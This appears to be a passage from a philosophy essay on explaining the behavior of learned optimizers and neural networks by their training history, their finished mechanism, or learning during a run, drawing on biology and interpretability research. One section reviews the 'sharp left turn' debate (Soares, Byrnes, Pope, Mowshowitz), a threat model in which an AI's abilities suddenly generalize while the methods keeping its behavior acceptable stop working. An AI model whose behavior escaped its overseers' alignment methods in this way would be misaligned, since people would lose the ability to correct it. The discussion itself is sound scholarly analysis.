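With an input of 3, h is 9. Each step now multiplies θ by about −1.86, and after two steps θ is about 3.5, further from the minimum than it started. A description of the present mechanism includes only the multiplication. Calling the result a failure requires a standard for what the optimizer is supposed to do, and its history provides one. In biology, too, something can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased kidney does. Garson lists this as one of the two marks of functional language in biology, along with its power to explain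 why something exists.

Derived functions are probably the best philosophical argument for giving the outermost process priority, because they let purposes pass down through the levels. Meta-training gives the optimizer its function, and the optimizer's updates and the weights they produce inherit functions in turn. But the inheritance is only partial, since the purpose of the chameleon's pattern depends on the carpet as well as on the mechanism. Similarly, someone who uses VeLO to train an image classifier supplies the loss, and that loss gives the resulting weights the function of classifying images.

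### Predicting behavior from the task

If a system does what paid off in training, we should be able to predict its behavior from the tasks and the score without looking inside it. Psychologists call this approach rational analysis. They describe a person's goal and environment, work out the best possible behavior, and compare it with what people do. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues propose using meta-learned networks for this kind of analysis.

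Their running example is a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose that average lengths across species follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The three insects average 14.3 cm. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate combines this average with the 10 cm typical of all species, each weighted by its precision:

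(3/4 × 14.3 + 1/9 × 10) / (3/4 + 1/9) ≈ 13.8

A neural network can learn to do this without anyone writing Bayes' rule into it. During meta-training, it sees lengths from many species and is rewarded for giving high probability to the next length. A theorem from 1975 shows that no prediction method has a better average score across species on this measure than the Bayesian one. So if the network is flexible enough and meta-training finds the best weights, its predictions will be Bayesian. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees meta-training will find those weights, but in practice the predictions of similar networks have often been close to Bayesian.

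Such a network predicts 13.8 rather than 14.3 because the species in its meta-training averaged 10 cm. This is an origin explanation, though it leaves out nearly everything that happened during meta-training. Binz and colleagues say that they set the process aside and study only its finished product. Their explanation depends on the meta-training objective and on the assumption that the network achieved it. That makes it hard to apply to VeLO, whose meta-training had no well-defined objective.

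McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Because these models had learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, the researchers expected them to do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a simple cipher, which takes the same procedure whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences correctly and 13% of improbable ones.

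Those percentages describe models from 2023 and are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the pattern behind them also appeared in a later model. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model with additional training in reasoning. It did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed less written reasoning, when the task or the answer was probable. An origin explanation can accommodate both results, since o1 was trained first to predict the next word and then with a different aim. But the 2023 prediction is stronger evidence, because McCoy and colleagues derived it before they looked at the errors.

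### Data, architecture and history

In one of the commentaries published with the proposal by Binz and colleagues, Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley asked whether children's learning changes with age because of the problems they face at each age or because of their mental capacities. This question became the theme of the published reply to the commentaries. For a meta-learned network, the corresponding question is whether the cause lies in its data or its architecture.

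Binz and colleagues answer that data matters more than researchers used to think. Ordinary networks have learned to combine known elements in new ways, and to act as if they were planning with a model of the world, without built-in machinery for either. They also cite two studies of vision networks in which training data affected how well the networks matched human brain activity or judgments much more than architecture did. This supports the origin view, since the data belongs to the training process.

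Other commentators asked where the data comes from. Calderan and Visalli asked what justifies choosing one set of training tasks over another, since the choice builds in assumptions just as a hand-written Bayesian model does. Binz and colleagues concede in their reply that meta-learned models have such assumptions, but argue that meta-training needs only samples, which researchers can collect from the world or from people, while a Bayesian model needs an explicit formula. Prat and Lamm called the question of what to learn the hard problem and pointed out that evolution solves it in nature. Binz and colleagues sympathize but do not want to simulate evolution to build a model of human thinking. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it means they end their explanation at the training tasks because it is convenient.

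Architecture matters too. The reply cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which in-context learning emerged only in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and only when the training data had certain statistical properties. Recurrent networks trained on the same data stored what they learned in their weights. Binz and colleagues conclude that a strict division between data and architecture is probably false.

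A small change to the worked example shows how much can depend on architecture. If the optimizer has two meta-parameters, one step size for the first step and another for the second, and the tasks and score stay the same, it can now finish both tasks with a loss of zero. With a step size of 0.25 followed by 1, it finishes the steep task on its first step and the gentle task on its second, without overshooting. With 1 followed by 0.25, it also reaches zero loss on both, but on the steep task it first jumps from 1 to −3.

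| Step sizes | θ on the gentle task | θ on the steep task | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.318, then 0.318 | 1 → 0.682 → 0.466 | 1 → −0.271 → 0.073 | 0.119 |
| 0.25, then 1 | 1 → 0.75 → 0 | 1 → 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 0.25 | 1 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −3 → 0 | 0 |

The last two optimizers score equally well, but one of them overshoots far more than the original did, so the tasks and the score cannot explain why a given optimizer of this kind overshoots. If meta-training takes small enough steps, the result depends on which of the two numbers was larger at the start. This still explains the behavior by its origin, but that origin is an accident of the optimizer's history rather than something that improved its score.

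Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend an origin view that allows for such accidents. They criticize most AI research for treating a model as a finished object and asking why it gave a certain output for a certain input. They would rather ask why the model developed the behavior, because an account of training applies to every model the training could produce, not just one set of weights. They propose to measure progress by three abilities: predicting a property before training ends, intervening while it is developing, and designing training that produces it.

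All three are easy in the original example, with its single step size. One can calculate φ in advance, or lower the weight of the gentle task partway through. Someone who wants a 10% overshoot can set that weight to about 0.042. For real models, researchers can do this reliably only for the training loss, which they predict from a model's size and the available computation. Biderman and colleagues add that such abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a result without explaining it.

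The best evidence for this view comes from cases where learning a structure's history changed how researchers understood it. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of image, and they once seemed a promising way to interpret these networks. Later work found that such neurons damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues then showed that they are left over from early training. Someone who assumed that every structure exists because it is useful would have kept looking for a benefit. Biologists face the same problem with vestiges such as the rudimentary eyes of some cave fish, which Garson discusses as a difficulty for the selected-effect theory. A common solution is to count only recent selection when assigning functions.

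Researchers can also test timing by experiment. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax suddenly, shortly before their grasp of grammar improves. When they changed when the representation appeared, the timing of the improvement in grammar changed too. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across training, but it supports explaining the behavior by its mechanism as much as by its training history, because the researchers established what the representation does by controlling when it formed.

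### Does selection explain individuals?

One objection would undermine the whole approach if it applied to meta-training. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who read at a third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on lessons and practice. Sober held that natural selection likewise explains why a population consists of organisms with a certain trait, but not why an individual organism has it.

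Birch reconstructs a 1995 argument by Sober that selection is irrelevant to why an individual has one trait rather than another. In the example, a parent with trait G has two offspring, also with G, while a rival with trait B has none, because selection favors G. If selection had favored B, the parent would either have had no offspring, in which case neither of these individuals would exist, or have had the same offspring with the same trait. Either way, no change in selection would have given either of them B.

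Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. A complex trait may need several mutations. Once selection has spread the first through a population, many more organisms carry it, so the next is more likely to occur in one that does. Selection therefore affects which traits come into existence, as well as filtering existing ones. Sober's defenders answered that the argument still holds for complex traits, because any given organism would have had the same genes or would never have been born. Neander's point about how traits arise seems right, but it isn't a direct answer to their argument.

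Birch instead rejects Sober's test. Suppose that a moth is dark because it inherited a gene for dark color, and that pale moths almost always die before breeding. If the moth's parents had been pale, the moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. Sober's test would then make the parents' genes irrelevant to the moth's color, which is absurd. Birch prefers Michael Strevens's test, in which we take the most plausible story where the other outcome happens and identify the events that would have to be different. Under that test, selection can help explain an individual's traits.

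The outcome of this dispute does not matter for meta-training, which passes even Sober's test. Meta-training adjusts a single φ and keeps no population. Without the gentle task, this same optimizer would have ended up with a step size of 0.25. Meta-training is more like the lessons than like the admission rule. Sober's argument would apply again if an optimizer with a different φ counted as a different optimizer. But then every meta-training update would destroy one optimizer and create another, and nobody who works with optimizers counts them that way.

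Sober's point does apply where people choose among finished or half-finished versions, as Metz and colleagues did when they returned to an earlier copy of VeLO's φ. Their choice explains why meta-training continued from that copy, but only the earlier updates can explain why the copy contained the numbers it did.

### From training to what a model lacks

People also use the origin view to argue that a system lacks something. For example, they argue that language models do not really reason because they learned only to predict the next word. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments of this type, which it calls etiological debunking. Some are meant to show that a mental capacity is superfluous because training already explains the behavior. Others are meant to rule out the capacity altogether, such as the argument that understanding requires a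 history of communicating with other speakers, which a model trained on text does not have.

An argument from superfluity succeeds only if the explanation from training competes with the one it is supposed to replace, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues think many arguments fail the first condition. Predicting the next word covers a huge variety of tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of a logical argument, and it may have learned to reason in order to do so. They allow that some cases pass. If a model's training data includes many descriptions of conscious experience, that plausibly explains why it produces such descriptions, and this explanation competes with the idea that it is reporting its own experiences.

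On the second test, they object that "it learned to predict the next word" fits any output, so it cannot be used to predict any particular one. That criticism is fair, but it does not apply to McCoy and colleagues, who used the probabilities of particular sentences to predict where GPT-4 would make mistakes. They also did not need to assume that the model lacked a capacity altogether, since it decoded some improbable sentences correctly.

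Narrow training does not imply narrow ability, even in the worked example. Meta-training used only inputs of 1 and 2, yet the optimizer reaches a lower loss with an input of 1.5 than with either.

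## The view that the finished mechanism explains behavior

Suppose someone who has never heard of meta-training types 0.318 into a gradient descent program as its step size, φ. On the steep task, the program overshoots just as the meta-trained optimizer does, because φ is 0.318 and h is 4. Gentle tasks cannot explain the program's overshoot, since they did not raise its φ above 0.25. The meta-trained optimizer has the same φ and faces the same h, so on the view that the finished mechanism explains behavior, its overshoot needs no further explanation.

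Meta-training on a single task could also produce this number. If the task's input is about 1.77, h is about 3.15 and the best step size, 1/h, is again 0.318. This optimizer is perfect on its own task but overshoots on the steep one. The three optimizers behave identically on every task, but an explanation based on their origins would have to be different for each.

The general claim is that two systems with the same parts and the same input behave alike, whatever their histories. If their behavior is partly random, both have the same probability of taking each action. This is hard to deny for software, since a copied program runs just as the original does.

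### Screening off

Let M be the full present state of a system, c its input and H its history. The claim then becomes

P(behavior | M, c, H) = P(behavior | M, c)

Once we know the system's state and input, learning its history does not change the probability of any behavior. Philosophers say that the state and input "screen off" the history. In a car, gas pedal pressure and throttle position both correlate with engine speed, but once we know the throttle position, the pedal pressure adds no information about engine speed.

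Wesley Salmon developed the concept of screening off in 1971, and Brandon (1982) brought it into biology in *The Levels of Selection*. Brandon asked at which level natural selection acts, which he thought biologists confused with the question of what the units of selection are. His main case was that an organism's phenotype, meaning its body and behavior, screens off its genes from its reproductive success. For example, a fox catches a slow hare regardless of which genes made it slow.

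In his reply, *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992), Elliott Sober attributes to Brandon the further suggestion that an event which screens off an earlier one also explains the effect better. The mechanism view would need something like this suggestion to defeat the origin view, but the suggestion is hard to defend. A phenotype comes later in the causal chain than the genes, and later causes usually screen off earlier ones. If screening off an earlier cause made a later one the better explanation, the best explanation would always be the last event before the effect.

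In the worked example, that event is the addition of −1.271 to θ. If θ starts at 1, this update takes it to −0.271 whatever φ and h were, so the update screens off φ just as φ screens off meta-training. But "the optimizer added −1.271" explains the overshoot poorly, because it covers only one step from one starting point. Someone who knows φ can work out that the optimizer overshoots whenever h is above 3.15 and never when it is below. The mechanism's coverage of so many cases makes it a good explanation, much more than its closeness to the effect does.

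Another problem is that screening off, in Brandon's sense, must work in only one direction, with M making H irrelevant but not the reverse. In the original example it works in both directions. A history of two tasks, runs of two steps and a summed loss can only lead to φ = 0.318, so someone who knows this history can already predict the overshoot, and learning φ adds nothing.

The asymmetry appears in the variant with two step sizes, where the same tasks and score can produce an optimizer that overshoots on the steep task or one that does not. The values of the two step sizes determine which it is. Real learned optimizers resemble this variant because their meta-training starts from random numbers and samples tasks at random. A complete record of every random number would again determine φ, but predicting φ from that record would require repeating the meta-training.

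### Functions without a history

Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) supports the mechanism view. Cummins rejected the idea that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. He defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, whereas the selected-effect theory defines function by the part's history. His definition makes every function relative to an analysis. As *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* restates it, a part functions as an F if it can do F in the system and an adequate analysis of the system's capacity cites this as part of the explanation.

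The optimizer can lower the loss because the gradient supplies a direction and a slope, φ converts the slope into a distance, and a subtraction moves the weight by that distance. Converting slopes into distances is therefore a function of φ, whether φ was learned or typed in by someone.

This makes many effects count as functions. Heart sounds have a function relative to the body's capacity to inform a doctor with a stethoscope. The overshoot would have one too if someone analyzed the optimizer's capacity to produce numbers of alternating sign. Cummins could accept both results, since he was explaining what systems can do. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts that goal but argues that he went too far in making origins entirely irrelevant to function. Millikan (2021) treats her own history-based functions and "Cummins functions" as separate notions, both apparently useful in biology.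 That seems right, because they are used to answer different questions.

In 1987, Donald Davidson published a thought experiment about how much a system can have without a history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica, Swampman. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *Retraction Watch*, Swampman "moves exactly as I did", goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy there. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insisted that there is one, because Swampman cannot recognize friends it has never met. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) also quotes his denial that Swampman means anything by its sounds or has any thoughts.

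Many philosophers have the opposite intuition about the thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them Swampman intuitionists and tries to reconcile them with those who think that mental content requires a history. The paper requires content to depend on structures whose continued presence has the kind of cause that gives them functions. Because this requirement concerns continued presence, a replica could meet it later, once its structures persist because of what they do.

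An optimizer could also have a swamp double if a faulty disk happened to fill with exactly the numbers in VeLO's φ. The double would train networks just as VeLO does, with the same steps and losses. But it could not generalize beyond its meta-training tasks or overfit to them, because it never had any. The finished mechanism therefore screens off its history only when behavior is described without reference to the past, with words such as "overshoots" rather than "overfits" or "recognizes".

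Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, object that the replica appears in a different place from Davidson. If so, the two receive different input, and the replica should not move exactly as Davidson did. The optimizer's double avoids this objection because the double and VeLO can receive identical gradients.

### Opening up a learned optimizer

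A complete list of a system's numbers is enough to make the screening-off equation true, but it explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could write a language model as a single huge formula and still have no idea why it behaves as it does. On their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, how they interact and how they are organized. Researchers can test such an explanation by intervening on one part while holding the others fixed and checking whether the behavior changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also want the steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps, since a wrong account can still give the right outputs.

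With one meta-parameter, the list and the explanation are the same thing. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues took on a much harder case in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Their optimizers were recurrent networks that received only the gradient g of a single weight, with a separate copy running for each weight. At each step, the network updates its memory s and then reads the weight update off it:

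s ← F(s, g)

θ ← θ + w·s

Meta-training sets F and the readout weights w. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems, whose losses are bowls like those in the worked example
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two parameters and a curved valley
- a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interlocking crescents of points
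- an image network with 82,250 parameters that classifies handwritten digits

On each task, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, although the researchers had tuned all three for that task.

In one of two analyses, they froze the learned optimizer's memory and plotted the weight update against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this curve is a straight line whose slope gives the step size. Familiar techniques change the curve in recognizable ways, so its shape helps identify what a learned optimizer is doing.

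| Technique | Effect on the curve | Where the learned optimizers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | moves up or down with past gradients | all four tasks |
| Gradient clipping | flattens for large gradients | clearly on Rosenbrock, hardly at all on linear regression |
| Step-size schedule | slope changes with time, whatever the gradients | linear regression and digits |
| Step-size adaptation | slope falls when gradients are large | the first three tasks, with a related effect on digits |

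The other way was to study how the memory changes by itself. The researchers searched for fixed points, which are memory states that stay put as long as the gradient does not change. Near a fixed point, a recurrent network is approximately linear, and its memory splits into independent components that each follow

v ← βv + αg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. The network's derivatives at the fixed point give β for each component. On the first three tasks, one or two components seemed to account for the momentum, and moving the memory along them shifted the curve up or down, as expected of momentum. On the digits, several components contributed to the momentum.

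To find the schedules, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the optimizer gradients of zero. Its memory still drifted toward a fixed point, in directions that do not affect the readout, so the weights stayed the same. But the drift changed the slope of the curve, which first rose and then fell. The optimizer had learned to track time, which it was not given as an input.

Holding the gradient at various nonzero values revealed step-size adaptation. Each value had its own fixed point, and these points formed an S-shaped curve, with the largest gradients at its ends. A run of large gradients pulls the memory toward one end, where the slope is shallower and the steps are therefore smaller. RMSProp and Adam produce a similar effect by dividing by the square root of an average of squared gradients.

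The most convincing result concerns a linear regression optimizer that performed only as well as momentum. One component dominated its memory. When the researchers ran that component alone, it matched the full optimizer almost exactly, so their explanation could replace the optimizer it explained.

Other findings are weaker. The digit optimizer took smaller steps for biases than for other weights, and larger steps in later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, and that the optimizer may be responding to something else that varies with depth. They also lacked an overall account of how the mechanisms fit together.

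Their optimizers also differ in design from the current ones. In Celo and Celo2, as Moudgil and colleagues describe them, a small network receives running averages of past gradients as inputs. Momentum in such an optimizer is not discovered during training, because people supplied the averages it is built from.

In *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, Jan Sobotka and colleagues studied how a learned optimizer changes its target network, without examining the optimizer's memory. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing the output. The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. The learned optimizer moved in such directions anyway, most strongly at the start of a run, when the loss fell fastest. Its updates were also largest then, and gradually became more like Adam's.

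When Sobotka and colleagues added a penalty for these moves to meta-training, the resulting optimizers were much slower. This suggests that the moves help, but the penalty also produced a different φ, which may have been worse for other reasons. A direct test would keep φ fixed and remove the forbidden component from each update.

Recent work has made some update rules easier to understand. *GradMetaNet* (2025) reports learned optimizers that use the curvature of the loss to avoid redundant steps on a two-parameter regression task. Most optimizers receive only the average gradient of a batch, which contains no information about local curvature. In the worked example, an optimizer that could measure the curvature h would take steps of 1/h and never overshoot. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) searches among short equations built from the ingredients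 of well-known optimizers, so the rules it finds don't have to be reverse engineered. But *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still names opaque internal states as a common obstacle for learned optimizers in general.

### What belongs to the present state

The screening-off equation depends on M being the full present state, and in a nested system it is not obvious what that includes. In the original example, φ and the current θ are enough. But suppose the optimizer also has a memory m of past gradients:

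m ← 0.5m + 0.5hθ

θ ← θ − φm

With φ at 0.318, θ at 1 and m at zero, six steps on the gentle task bring θ down to 0.044. The seventh takes it to −0.005, past the minimum. If someone resets m to zero just before that step, θ falls only to 0.037. So φ and θ alone no longer determine whether the optimizer overshoots, even on a task where it didn't overshoot before.

Adding m to the state restores the equation. But m is a record of the gradients so far, with older ones weighted less, so the present state now screens off the run's history partly because it contains a summary of that history.

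A theorem in *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (Sober 2013) suggests that this situation is common. In a fairly general setting, if several causes together screen off one event from another, none of them does so alone. There are exceptions outside that setting, but the theorem is a reason to be wary of inferring "φ screens off the history" from "the full state screens off the history". For a computer program, the claim about the full state is nearly always true, but the claim about φ is often false.

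The state may also have to include the planned length of the run. VeLO's updates depend on the fraction of the run completed, so two copies with the same φ, memory and target network will behave differently if their users have specified different run lengths. One can count the specified length as part of M or as part of the input c, and the equation holds either way.

In-context learning raises the same problem. If M is a language model's weights, the examples the model reads are part of the input, and the mechanism adapts to them. If M also includes the model's internal activity after it has read the examples, the adaptation is already part of the mechanism, and the reading is part of the mechanism's history. *Generalized Residual Closure* (2026), a formal account of learning systems, leaves such choices to the user, who can declare an initialization, an adaptation rule or an optimizer to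 be part of the state.

What M includes determines which process we credit for the behavior. If M is φ alone, the gradients of the current run still affect the behavior, so learning during the run helps explain it. If M includes everything, the equation holds, but it no longer gives us a reason to credit the learned rule over what the system has learned since the run began.

### Why this mechanism and not another

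Even with M settled, screening off applies only to behavior. The three optimizers from the start of this section overshoot for the same reason, and knowing φ makes their histories irrelevant to the overshoot. Their histories still explain why each has a φ of 0.318. A person typed the value into one, a compromise between two tasks produced it in another, and a single task with an input of 1.77 produced it in the third.

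The momentum-like optimizer shows how the two explanations fit together. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that it had one dominant component, with a particular β and step size, which explains how the optimizer behaves. Both values matched the best momentum settings for that set of regression problems, which one can derive without examining the optimizer's internals. That match, together with the fact that meta-training searched for a low loss, explains why the component has those values.

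Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that historical functions also help explain how bodies and brains operate, even though having been selected does not itself cause anything in the present. A physiologist describing a kidney, for instance, has to know which of its many effects belong to its normal working. The reverse engineers did something similar when they asked what benefit several of the mechanisms they found provided.

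On the digit task, the curve of updates against gradients flattened for large gradients and then bent back, so that beyond a certain point a larger gradient produced a smaller update. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same bend in optimizers they had trained from different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They could plot the curve exactly, but they did not know what good the bend does, if any.

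## The view that learning during the run explains behavior

The same copy of VeLO can train an image classifier and then a language model, and the two networks behave quite differently. Since φ has the same value in both runs and comes from the same meta-training, something in the runs themselves must explain the difference. The view that learning during the run explains behavior holds that the outer process only builds a learner, and that what the learner does depends on what it encounters.

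In the worked example, the best θ has always been zero. Suppose it is 5 on a new steep task, with loss 2(θ − 5)². The finished optimizer takes θ from 1 to 6.08 and then to 4.71. Neither φ nor the two tasks that produced it contain any information about the number 5. That information reached θ through the gradients of this run, so the run explains where θ ends up. φ still explains how θ gets there, including the overshoot past 5.

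The rule matters less to the result as the run gets longer. After 20 steps on this task, θ is 5.000 to three decimals whether the step size is 0.318 or 0.1, and someone who sees only the final weight can't tell which rule produced it. This is true only if the loss has a single minimum and both step sizes are small enough to converge. If a task has several minima, the rule can also affect which one the run reaches.

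### An argument from biology

The psychobiologist Henry Plotkin made a similar case about animals in *Darwin Machines and the Nature of Knowledge* (1993). An animal's genes reflect the conditions in which its ancestors survived, and the animal keeps those genes for life, even if conditions have changed. Plotkin argued that learning exists because natural selection cannot adapt genes in advance to the conditions an animal will face. Genes alone therefore cannot explain what the animal learns.

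A simple calculation shows when learning does better than instinct. Suppose an animal chooses between left and right 100 times, and the food stays on one side for its whole life but can change sides between generations. An animal that picks its first side at random and then goes where the food is chooses correctly 99.5 times on average. An animal born to go left averages 50 correct choices if the food is equally likely to be on either side. It does better than the learner only if the food is on the left in more than 99.5% of generations.

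A learner born in a generation when food is on the left can have the same genes as one born when food is on the right. Those genes explain why each learner returns to the side where it found food, but not why one goes left and the other goes right.

Plotkin's premise needs a qualification, because selection can prepare animals for some things that none of their ancestors encountered. *How evolution learns to generalise* compares this with a trained network that handles new inputs. Both work without foresight, but only if the new conditions share regularities with the old ones. The learner in the calculation relies on such a regularity, since going back to the same side helps only if food stays where it was. Genes can therefore carry information about how the world tends to behave without carrying any about which side the food is on.

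Plotkin also held that biological evolution, individual learning and culture all work by variation and selection. Wynne (2001), in *Universal Plotkinism*, finds this idea useful for studying how learning evolved, but thinks the links Plotkin draws between evolution and individual behavior are still somewhat confused. Papineau (1994), in *Reason not the breed*, objects on more basic grounds. He accepts that biology can explain our basic intellectual abilities, but argues that most human knowledge comes from using them deliberately. To understand why a mathematician accepts a theorem, we need to know what the mathematician was trying to do. This argument counts against Plotkin's theory of knowledge, but it strengthens the case for explaining behavior by what happens within a lifetime.

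Learning may affect evolution in return. *DNA Dispose, but Subjects Decide* argues that animals' decisions, based on experience and learned skills, contribute to the formation of new species, and gives Darwin's finches as an example. If so, one could not fully explain the outer process, evolution, without the inner one, learning.

### Evolution as a model of AI training

The same argument appears in a dispute about whether human evolution is evidence about the future of AI. The dispute concerns the "sharp left turn", which the researcher Nate Soares predicted in 2022. In this scenario, an AI's abilities at some point suddenly extend to many new fields, while the methods that had kept its behavior acceptable stop working. His main analogy was that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people invented condoms once they could reason about the matter.

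*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) questions the analogy's assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come from an automated outer search that does most of the work of designing an inner algorithm nobody understands, as evolution did with the brain. Byrnes expects people to write the inner algorithm themselves, and he expects any outer search to adjust only a few settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. He prefers to compare evolution with engineers, the genome with the program code, lifetime learning with training, and an adult with the trained model.

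On this view, almost everything a person knows comes from lifetime learning. Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses. He later added that synapse count does not directly measure stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of synapses would store nothing. The comparison still makes it implausible that the genome contains most of an adult's knowledge. But a small amount of information can have a large effect. In the worked example, φ is a single number, and it determines whether a run converges.

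Byrnes also describes a system that never stops learning. If someone asks it a question at time 0 and it answers at time 10, what it learns in the first half of that interval is essential to what it does in the second. He thinks human learning works this way and AGI plausibly will too. Such a system would have no finished mechanism to study separately from its learning.

Byrnes's expectation that people will write the learning algorithms has held up less well. He argued that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and he thought they rested on simple principles. As far as he knew, meta-learning had either only adjusted parameters in human designs or not produced leading results. DiscoRL is a later counterexample, though Celo2, which relies heavily on hand-designed parts, fits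 his view better.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*), Pope (2023) compares the number of steps taken by evolution and by learning within a lifetime. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step. Pope says that in most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope thinks this is enough to explain the sudden growth in human abilities.

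Pope argues that evolution shaped people's learning processes and did not select their behaviors directly. Because people keep learning throughout their lives, he describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, and rejects the usual description of modern humans as a system trained in one environment and deployed in another. If their behavior differs, the first place to look for an explanation is what each group learned.

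This argument is stronger than the one from step count, because the number of inner steps measures how much opportunity the inner process had to shape behavior, not how much it did. A network that has already reached a minimum can stay almost unchanged through a billion updates.

Pope also argues that AI developers do not train models the way evolution produced humans, which would mean starting inner learners from scratch, letting them take billions of steps, making one change to the outer process and then deleting them all. This is true of the ordinary language models he was writing about, but the meta-training of VeLO, a learned optimizer, was much closer to his description of evolution. Each update of φ took more than eight million inner steps, and the next runs started again from random weights.

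### Replies to Pope

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that treating each person as a fresh run leaves evolution out of the system. He agrees that this would explain why ancestral and modern humans behave differently. But it would also mean that a learner's eventual goals depend heavily on the details of its training, which he does not find reassuring about AI.

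Mowshowitz adds that the outer process keeps acting on the inner one. Some past cultures, such as monastic forms of religion, stayed small because they were bad at reproducing. So selection still limits what people learn from each other, though he thinks it does so less effectively now that culture changes faster. An explanation based on lifetime learning should therefore allow for selection's effect on which cultures are around to learn from.

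His other objection concerns evidence. If human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and people had consciously tried to maximize their descendants, everyone would have taken this as a reason to expect the same of AI. What actually happened must then be evidence too. Pope replied in terms of probabilities. Let G be the claim that general features of optimization cause sudden jumps in ability. On his reading, Soares assumes that

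P(human jump | G) ≈ 1 and P(human jump | not G) ≈ 0

which would make the human jump strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the second probability is also close to 1, because cultural transmission would have produced the jump anyway. In that case, the jump does not favor either side.

The reasoning is valid, but it requires near certainty about how the human jump happened. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, another reply, calls part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Suppose there is a 20% chance that culture would not have produced the jump without G. The second probability is then 0.8, and seeing the jump raises the probability of G from 50% to 56%. That is weak evidence, so Pope is right that the analogy cannot support much, but "no evidence" is too strong.

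In January 2025, Byrnes reviewed the whole dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from the likely training of AGI for us to draw detailed lessons from it. But he thinks Pope explains only part of cultural progress. Pope covers how people produce ideas and pass them on, but not how they select the better ideas and keep building on them. A learner that does all of this can go far beyond anything it was taught.

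Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, then tests the design in Africa. She leaves and returns in 2025 to find people eating ice cream, playing video games and taking hormonal birth control. Their brains are much the same, so the design cannot explain what has changed.

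In the story, people invented most of what surprises Ev. They changed their own surroundings, and later generations learned from the result. So a list of what a learner encountered doesn't fully explain its behavior, since the learner or others like it may have produced much of what is on the list. Ev's design still matters. Learning explains how people came to make ice cream, but they like it partly because Ev gave them a taste for sugar.

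### An experiment with three loops

The calculation about food assumed a learning rule and ignored how a brain could come to have one. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* notes that many studies of the evolution of learning do the same, assuming that evolution will find the best outcome whatever the mechanism. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) instead evolved small neural networks that learn by changing their own connections, and tested them on a task that had played no part in their evolution.

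In each trial, a network receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. A task specifies the right answer for each of the four possible pairs, so there are 16 tasks. Miconi withheld one task from evolution, that of saying whether the two signals are the same. He also withheld its opposite, because a network that had evolved to do the opposite task would only have needed to reverse its answers. This left 14 tasks.

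The withheld task is a simplified version of the one the monkeys learned in the early experiment on learning to learn. The first signal represents which of two objects the experimenter lifts, and the second represents whether there is food under it. The answer represents the object to choose next, which is 1 when the signals match and 0 when they differ.

| Loop | One pass | What it learns | Where it stores this |
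|---|---|---|---|
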